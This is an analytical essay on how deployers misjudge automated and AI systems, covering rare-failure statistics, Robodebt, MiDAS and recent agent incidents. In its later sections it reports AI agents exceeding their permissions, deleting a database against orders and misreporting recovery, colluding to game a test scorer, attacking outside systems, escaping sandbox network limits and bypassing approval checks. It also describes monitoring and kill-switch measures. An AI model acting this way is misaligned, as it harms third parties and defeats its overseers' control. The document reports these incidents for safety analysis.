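People and organisations tend to repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. When they avoid something, they stop getting information about it, so they don't find out if they have judged it too harshly. If they have judged it too kindly, they keep using it and find out. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid and never sits on one again, even a cold one.

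Suppose an AI system gains a firm an average of $10,000 a month, but monthly results vary by chance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20,000. If 100 firms try the system and drop it when the first month shows a loss, about 31 will drop it, and all of them will still think a year later that it loses money.

Now suppose the system really loses $10,000 a month on average, with the same variation. About 31 of the 100 firms will see a gain in the first month and keep the system. But the average of 12 monthly results has a standard deviation of only about $5,800, so after a year no more than about four of the 100 firms will still have seen an average gain. Chance misleads the same number of firms at first in both cases, but most of the overly optimistic mistakes are corrected within the year, while the overly pessimistic ones last.

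Denrell and March showed that this process works against risky or new options, even if nobody dislikes risk or change. A risky option is more likely to give a bad result at first, and a new one often does badly until people have practiced with it. AI systems are often both. They also keep improving, so an estimate that was fair when a firm withdrew its system becomes too low even if the firm makes no further mistakes.

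The example assumes that firms can measure their results. If an optimistic firm can't see the errors its system makes, using the system for longer won't correct the firm's opinion. A pessimistic firm may learn from its competitors or its own staff. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, employees used AI for work tasks at 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so some managers could learn a good deal by asking their staff. A firm that reverses only part of its automation can also keep learning from the system. Klarna never switched its chatbot off, so it could watch the chatbot improve before giving AI more work.

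The Spanish survey shows roughly how often firms try robots again after giving them up completely. Of the 247 firms that stopped using robots, 70 (28%) later reported using them again. A few of those 70 may never have stopped, but answered the survey wrongly one year. The other 177 did not report robots again while the survey followed them, although robots were spreading through Spanish industry for most of that time. Many of these firms were small and may have been right not to try again. Others may have judged robots by a machine they scrapped years earlier.

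## Why are rare and severe failures discovered late?

A firm that keeps using an automated system learns only about failures that happen often enough to appear in the system's results. If a failure happens once in 10,000 tasks, a firm that tries the system on 1,000 tasks will probably not see it.

### What a clean trial proves

Suppose a system fails on each task with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

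*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody in a trial had. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.3%, so a firm that goes on to run 500,000 tasks a year can't rule out 1,500 failures a year.

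The true number may be zero, so the bound isn't a forecast. The bound assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

Suppose a system saves $4 a task after the cost of supervision, but one task in 10,000 goes wrong and costs $200,000. Failures then cost an average of $20 a task, so the firm loses an average of $16 per task. A pilot of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including no failures, in which case it will show savings of $4,000. If the firm then runs 500,000 tasks a year, it can expect to save $2 million and lose $10 million to about 50 failures each year.

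The pilot will also mislead the firm in the other 10% of cases, because a single failure in 1,000 tasks makes failures appear to cost an average of $200 a task, ten times the true figure.

The break-even error rate here is $4/$200,000, or one in 50,000. To be 95% confident that the system's error rate is below that, the firm needs about 150,000 tasks without a failure. Even a system that fails half as often as the break-even rate has only a 22% chance of passing this test, so a firm that requires it will reject most systems worth having.

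How long a rare failure stays hidden depends on how many tasks the system handles. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks on average takes about a week to first appear at 500,000 tasks a year, but about five years at 2,000 tasks a year.

### The limits of testing

Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

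If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing it. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so two months of driving without a reported injury could show that the fleet matches the human injury rate. Testing could therefore produce good evidence about injuries but almost none about deaths.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about software. Suppose an observer who starts with no opinion about a program watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is then

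*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for some time without a failure has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Critical systems on airliners are supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. An observer who relied on testing alone would need to watch for about 114,000 years to check this.

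People usually know something about a system before they test it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) reworked the RAND calculation to include such knowledge. If engineers are already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million. Prior knowledge can therefore replace a lot of testing, but someone has to justify the initial confidence.

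Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need highly reliable software. They cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The plant needed separate safety mechanisms to do better than that.

### Updates during the test

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. When engineers fix a fault, they may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to become confident in the fix.

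Evidence from the old version still has some value if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and its maker then updates it. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the maker needs no additional miles if it is certain that the new version is at least as safe. It needs another 19 million if it is 99% sure, and 170 million if it is 80% sure. Even a small doubt adds millions of miles because the maker is trying to prove that deaths are very rare.

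Evidence of a system's safety also counts for less when its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter can count 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios as about 120 failure-free summer ones.

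AI vendors often update their models, which limits how much evidence a firm can gather about any one version. If a firm runs 5,000 tasks between updates, it can never use the rule of three to put the upper bound on a version's failure rate below 0.06%, or about one failure in 1,700 tasks, however many years it uses the product.

### Searching for rare AI failures

Testing an AI model is cheaper than driving a car, but measuring rare failures still takes many tests. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes some ten million random tests. They gave small language models many versions of the same school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers, and found that failures clustered on certain inputs. In one problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's failures came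 when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. By testing such inputs more often and correcting the estimate for this oversampling, they cut the number of tests by a factor of up to 156.

When failures cluster in one kind of case, an ordinary pilot may include no such cases, and the firm then learns nothing about them. Metrorail's managers had this problem with snow. The rule of three doesn't help, because it applies only to cases like those the firm tried.

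Developers can also extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each test question's chance of producing a harmful answer, even when that chance was small, and used the riskiest questions to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that such a forecast may be wrong if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked.

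OpenAI tried to avoid that problem by testing new models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an older ChatGPT model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. But for GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases of a behaviour they call "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. Even at the higher rate, a firm that piloted the model on 1,000 replies would have had a 70% chance of seeing no calculator hacking.

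### How quiet periods weaken the checks

The way an organisation responds to success can make a rare failure more likely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets, which was not supposed to happen. Because the shuttles came back safely, engineers and managers gradually accepted the damage. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people depart from a standard without disaster and the departure becomes the new standard.

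Before *Challenger*'s final launch, the shuttles had flown 24 missions without a loss. Even if every mission had been equally risky, that record could not have ruled out a loss rate as high as 12%. The missions weren't equally risky, because *Challenger* took off on an unusually cold morning and cold made the seals stiffer.

Something similar can happen when a deployer reduces human review of a machine's work. Suppose staff check all 5,000 of a system's decisions in one quarter and find ten serious errors. The manager thinks that is acceptable and has them check only 1,000 the next quarter, when they find two. A report on "errors found" will show an 80% drop, although the system still makes one serious error per 500 decisions. The manager may then cut the checks again.

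### When relaxing checks is sensible

Checking a system at the same rate forever, whatever its record, would be wasteful. A check that catches every error is worth its cost only if the error rate is above the cost of the check divided by the cost of an error. If a check costs $0.50 and an error costs $50, that threshold is 1%. By the rule of three, a firm can reasonably stop checking after about 300 tasks without an error. If an error costs $200,000, the threshold is one in 400,000, and the firm needs about 1.2 million tasks without an error. A month without errors can therefore justify dropping a check for the $50 error but be almost irrelevant to a check for the $200,000 one.

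The record is also relevant only if the firm examined the tasks well enough to find the errors, the future tasks resemble the past ones, and the system is the same. *Challenger*'s record failed at least the second condition, since the earlier launches had been in warmer weather.

Researchers have developed more formal ways to relax checks. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts grade a sample of an AI system's pilot answers, and the organisation uses the grades to choose which later answers to release without review. It can cap the error rate among released answers and set a small probability that the chosen rule will exceed that cap. This suits work where errors do similar amounts of harm, but if one error in a thousand is a disaster, a cap on the overall error rate does little to prevent it.

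Operators can also deploy in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the evidence from each period of safe operation limits how much risk the operator takes in the next. Littlewood and Strigini's formula can be used to estimate roughly how long the next stage can be. If an operator has no prior opinion of the system's reliability and wants a 90% chance that the next stage will be free of failures, that stage can be one-ninth as long as the failure-free record so far, or 1,000 tasks after 9,000 without a failure.

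### When somebody else pays

In the earlier example, one $200,000 failure in every 10,000 tasks made the system a bad purchase. Suppose customers or strangers bear $190,000 of that cost and the deployer bears only $10,000. Failures then cost the deployer an average of $1 a task, against a saving of $4. The deployer gains $3 a task even though society loses $16, so the deployer has no financial reason to stop using the system, even if it knows the failure rate exactly.

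Lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity can shift the consequences back to the deployer, but usually after a delay. The victims first have to realise that a machine made a mistake, then prove it and find somebody with the power to act. Two governments' attempts to automate benefit checks show how long this can take. Errors were common in both, so rarity can't explain the delay.

### Robodebt

In July 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover overpayments from people who had received welfare since the 2010–11 financial year. The department relied on income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights to work out how much benefit they should have received.

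Averaging income over a year gives the wrong fortnightly figure for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging assigns $500 of income to every fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden $6,500 while on benefits. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who reported to the later inquiry, explains that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

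Before the scheme, staff investigated mismatches between tax and welfare records and could ask employers for details. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. By the time it ended, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 each. Some of these people may have been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones.

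In January and February 2015, before the Robodebt scheme began, the Department of Social Services repeatedly told the Department of Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose that the department intended to use averaging, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found it misleading. The commission recorded that the scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and that later budgets expanded it.

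Andrew Wilkie, a member of parliament, heard from distressed constituents and writes in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023) that he warned the Ombudsman and ministers as early as 2016. By the end of that year, Robodebt faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The scheme continued despite several official inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

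In November 2019, while a recipient was challenging her debt in the Federal Court, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. Robodebt had lasted more than four years. The royal commission reported in July 2023, and Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes its description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

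The scheme was a budget measure, and a false debt looked like money owed to the government. Unless somebody checked the debts, a higher error rate would have made the scheme look more successful. If the pilot counted debts raised instead of debts that were correct, running it for longer would not have helped.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. From October 1, 2013, to August 7, 2015, it made fraud findings without human backup, some in cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency has acknowledged that the system falsely accused about 20,000 people in those 22 months. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that some of those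 falsely accused faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). This rate applies to findings the computer made (Associated Press, 2017). If 93% of findings are wrong, the chance that three random ones are all correct is about one in 3,000. An official could have discovered the problem in the first week by spending an afternoon checking a few findings.

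People had some involvement in about 28,000 other fraud findings, but many of those were wrong too. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 47.5% of the ones it reviewed that year. If the same share of all 28,000 were wrong, the agency had made about 13,000 more false findings. Involving a person was therefore not enough to prevent many false findings, though the gap between 93% and 47.5% doesn't measure how much human review helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

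Appeals might have warned the agency sooner. In February 2016 the state auditor found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). This was a good reason to check a random sample of all the findings, though it doesn't prove that 92% of them were wrong, because innocent people are more likely to appeal. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice of the accusations, which kept them from appealing in time and so weakened one of the few signals that could have revealed the agency's mistakes.

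There were other warnings. In September 2014, CSG, a consultancy, reported that tasks from old cases made up a third of the agency's workload and were more complicated, partly because the data had been converted from earlier systems. FOX 17 broadcast a series of reports about people the system had wrongly accused. The Associated Press counted at least five critical audits of the agency from 2011 to January 2017, though some of the criticism concerned other matters, such as the agency's failure to pursue employers who owed money.

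Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August. In the autumn, it said employees would double-check the system's results. The reversal was partial, since MiDAS still identified suspected fraud but no longer decided cases alone. The state did not publish the 93% error rate until December 2016, 16 months after the fully automated findings stopped.

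### What commercial reversals reveal about safety

Commercial reversals are good evidence of how deployers first judge a system. A manager who generalises from a few successes, or picks the project with the most optimistic forecast, can make the same mistake whether the machine might drop fibreglass mats or kill somebody. Robodebt and MiDAS show that public bodies can leave a bad system running for years.

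But we can learn much less from commercial reversals about how soon a deployer will correct a dangerous mistake. Tesla could count its cars every week, and McDonald's could see staff stepping in on a fifth of its orders. A firm that responds well to such obvious failures may have no way to notice a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks, and little reason to look for one that mostly hurts other people.

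The number of reversals is therefore a poor measure of safety. Suppose 100 firms each run the 1,000-task pilot of the system that loses $16 a task. About ten will see a failure and withdraw the system, while the other 90 will deploy it. Someone who counts only reversals will conclude that the system suits 90 of the firms, even though it suits none of them. The ten that withdrew it may look too cautious until the others have run enough tasks to see failures too.

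## Has generative AI been given unsafe authority before firms corrected course?

Several organisations have let generative AI act without a person approving each step, found that it did something they had not meant to allow, and then reduced its authority. They include a charity, a software start-up, Amazon and OpenAI. The harm ranged from bad dieting advice to a break-in at another company.

### A charity's chatbot and a deleted database

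In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, decided to close its helpline but kept a chatbot called Tessa, which advised people at risk of an eating disorder. Nobody reviewed its replies before they went out. NEDA had decent evidence for trusting it, including a trial with about 700 women, but the chatbot in that trial could give only replies that people had written in advance. Cass, the company that ran the software, later added generative AI, and NEDA said it had not approved the change.

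That May, an activist posted advice from Tessa about cutting calories and losing weight, which could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew the chatbot within days but did not reopen the helpline. Its chief executive said more than 2,500 people had used Tessa without the charity seeing anything like this. The bad advice may have been rare, or NEDA may have missed earlier examples.

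In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. The agent had access to his live database. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data.

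Lemkin saw the damage almost at once and recovered the records, so the harm was small. Replit's chief executive apologised and within days announced that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. It also planned a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. Separating the databases reduced the agent's authority, which Lemkin's instruction had not done because the agent could still delete the data.

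### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, stopped working. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". One of the newspaper's four sources said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*.

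Amazon replied that the cause was user error: somebody had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions that determines what a person or program may do. The company said this could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. In a comment quoted by Gizmodo, it called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it.

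Amazon is right that ordinary automation can cause outages, including much worse ones. Fortune (2021) reported that in December 2021 a program meant to make Amazon's network more reliable set off a surge of traffic that cut some customers off from its cloud. The surge also disabled Amazon's monitoring, which prolonged the outage. Engadget reported that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo.

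Giving excessive permissions to an agent is more dangerous than giving them to an ordinary program. A program runs only the commands that somebody wrote, while an agent chooses its own commands and may use access that nobody knew it had. If the Financial Times described the outage correctly, an engineer with the same role might well have tried something milder than deleting the environment. In that case, the outage could have required both the misconfigured role and the agent's choice.

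In either account, someone delegated too much authority. A role's permissions are the authority the deployer grants, so "misconfigured access" is more a description of that mistake than a different explanation. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to production systems, the ones its customers depend on. It has not said how soon after the outage it did so.

The newspaper also reported at least one other outage involving AI. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but both accounts may be true, because Gizmodo reports that the other incident did not affect any customer-facing AWS service.

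Both sides had reasons to favor their own account. Amazon sells Kiro, so it would rather blame the permissions than the tool. It had also set a goal of having 80% of its developers use AI for coding every week, which could push people to give an agent jobs they would otherwise do themselves. But Gizmodo says many engineers would have preferred other companies' tools, and annoyed employees may exaggerate a tool's failures.

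The Financial Times and Amazon disagreed again in March 2026, this time about outages in Amazon's retail business. The newspaper reported that an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" connected with AI-assisted changes to software, and that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague's approval for such changes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI, that AI-written code had caused none of them, and that it had introduced no such rule.

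The accounts of the rule contradict each other, and outsiders can't tell which is right without seeing Amazon's instructions to its engineers. The dispute about the trend is harder to settle, even with a reliable count of incidents. Suppose one of four outages involved AI. If engineers used AI for half of their changes, AI-assisted changes caused outages at a third of the rate of other changes. If they used it for only a tenth, AI-assisted changes caused outages at three times the rate of other changes. These cases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes Amazon's software less reliable, but the December outage is reasonable evidence that Amazon gave a tool more access than it had intended.

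### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI had much better information than those deployers, because it built the models and had been testing them for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. The agents could run code in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they had reduced safeguards so that the company could measure the full risk. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being told to, and broke into its systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

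Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test from July 7 to 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the motive they gave most often was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

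Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) gives larger numbers, with thousands of agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages, but these may include activity outside that week. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure continued after July 13. So there were signs of trouble about two months before the attack, though it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI recognised them at the time.

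The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI, so their account of the agents' behaviour is good evidence. Their agreement with the company did not cover how well its safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate, and the evidence on those questions comes mostly from OpenAI.

A month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay could have made the harm worse, because the people responsible for a system can't look for damage until they know about the breach.

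### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that after the Hugging Face attack, the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When the paper was published on August 18, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

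Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so some training and other runs with tools went unmonitored. After the attack, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involved tools, at least for models as capable as Sol, one of the models in the attack. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did. The expense of monitoring is part of *c*, the cost of supervision in the break-even formula, and a firm that had left it out of its plans would have overestimated its gains from agents.

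The new system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the run, Fortune (2026) reported. In July more than 50 agents had posted on the message board within a few hours of its first message, so a pause after an hour might have stopped most of the cooperation, if the monitors had recognised the problem. The monitors rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which Fortune points out doesn't always reveal a model's real aims. OpenAI said it had designed its training to reduce that risk.

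On September 20, less than five weeks after OpenAI described these changes, a research model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the internet, according to the company's explanation quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

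The first assumption was wrong, but the second seems to have held, since EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitors detected the model. Detection is only useful if someone can stop the model, however, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

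During that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. The company described further changes on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes, models and their safeguards must now pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI trains its research models without live internet access and has teams of models test the barriers. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt instruction. The company also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they needed more time to meet its safety standards.

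OpenAI made a similar correction with a model it had built to work for long periods. The model had bypassed an approval system through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, created new tests based on the incidents, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of judging each one separately.

These were partial reversals. OpenAI kept its agents and continued to build stronger ones, but gave them less access and required more human review before each new stage. Outsiders still have limited ability to check how well this works. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

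### Misjudged ability and misjudged restraint

GM, Tesla and McDonald's overestimated what a machine could do, whereas OpenAI's sandboxes failed because its agents could do more than the sandboxes could contain. OpenAI also overestimated how reliably the agents would stay within the test's limits when crossing those limits would help them finish the task.

The other cases fit this distinction between ability and restraint less neatly. NEDA thought Tessa could give only approved replies, so it underestimated what the updated software could produce. Lemkin overestimated how reliably Replit's agent would obey an instruction. Amazon said it had misjudged what it had authorised, which is a mistake about neither ability nor restraint, though it might have done no harm if the agent had been well restrained.

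The two kinds of mistake can be separated in the break-even formula. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the system fails at its task and *L*₁ the cost of such a failure. Let *p*₂ be the chance that it does something outside its task that the deployer would have forbidden, and *L*₂ the cost of that. Then

net gain = *s* − *c* − *p*₁*L*₁ − *p*₂*L*₂

Suppose an agent saves $4 a task after the cost of supervision. It fails on 5% of tasks at a cost of $50 each, which averages $2.50 a task. Once in 100,000 tasks, it damages another system at a cost of $100,000, which averages $1 a task. The deployer gains $0.50 a task. A newer agent fails on only 1% of tasks, which cuts the average cost of failures to $0.50 a task. It damages other systems no more often, but it can get into more of them, so each incident costs $500,000, which averages $5 a task. The deployer now loses $1.50 a task, even though the newer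 agent fails at its tasks one-fifth as often.

A pilot would probably show the improvement but, by the rule of three, would be far too short to rule out the new danger. Tests of ability can even favor agents that lack restraint, because an agent that cheats undetected scores higher, and a buyer may take the score as evidence of skill.

Newer models may also be better restrained, which would lower *p*₂, perhaps by enough to outweigh the higher *L*₂. But a deployer has to measure restraint separately, because good performance on the task is poor evidence of it. Three incidents inside Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, illustrate the problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one in which somebody asked the company's coding agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In another,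 the agent tried to stop so many processes that it would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automatic check blocked both actions, so they did no damage.

### How users supervise agents as they gain experience

The best data on how much authority people give to agents come from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before each action by default, but users could approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

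Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to new users checking each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. If these shares are the same for new and experienced users, new users correct the agent or give it missing context in about 1.6% of turns, and experienced users do so in about 2.9%. People who remain after 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up sooner, so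 experience may explain only part of the change.

Anthropic thinks its users could delegate more. In early January 2026, only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 45 minutes, while METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, which gives users little reason to leave an agent unsupervised. The estimate measures ability, so users can't use it to predict how much restraint an agent will show.

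Most of what agents do appears to be fairly safe. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. If irreversible actions were as likely as others to lack a safeguard, about 1,600 of them would have had none. Claude made these classifications and couldn't see safeguards elsewhere in a customer's system, so the true number may be lower.

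Human approval is a weak safeguard when people have to give it constantly. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. That rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. But the company also paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

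The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than ordinary users would. But their decline over a session fits older research Bainbridge cited on how attention fades when people monitor a machine.

Anthropic's solution, "auto mode", has another AI system check actions. It blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems, and allows the rest. In this experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total from 937 to just 943.

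On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. This gave the agent more authority while OpenAI was taking some away from its own agents. The change may still have made Claude Code safer, because a quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with all permission checks switched off. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

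All these data come from Anthropic, which benefits when customers delegate more. It reports that teams using auto mode submitted about 25% more proposed code changes. The experiment is more convincing than the comparison of flagged sessions because the testers and the automatic check judged the same commands. Auto mode still missed 11% of them, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice can be consistent with the testers' poor results if people pay more attention to a few important decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to perform single actions.

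### A repeated pattern or a few incidents?

Some of these cases suggest that firms tend to delegate first and add safeguards later. Replit separated its customers' databases after an agent deleted one, Amazon required peer review after an outage, and OpenAI extended its monitoring after an attack on another company. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models reached real organisations during evaluations. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments, according to EconoTimes.

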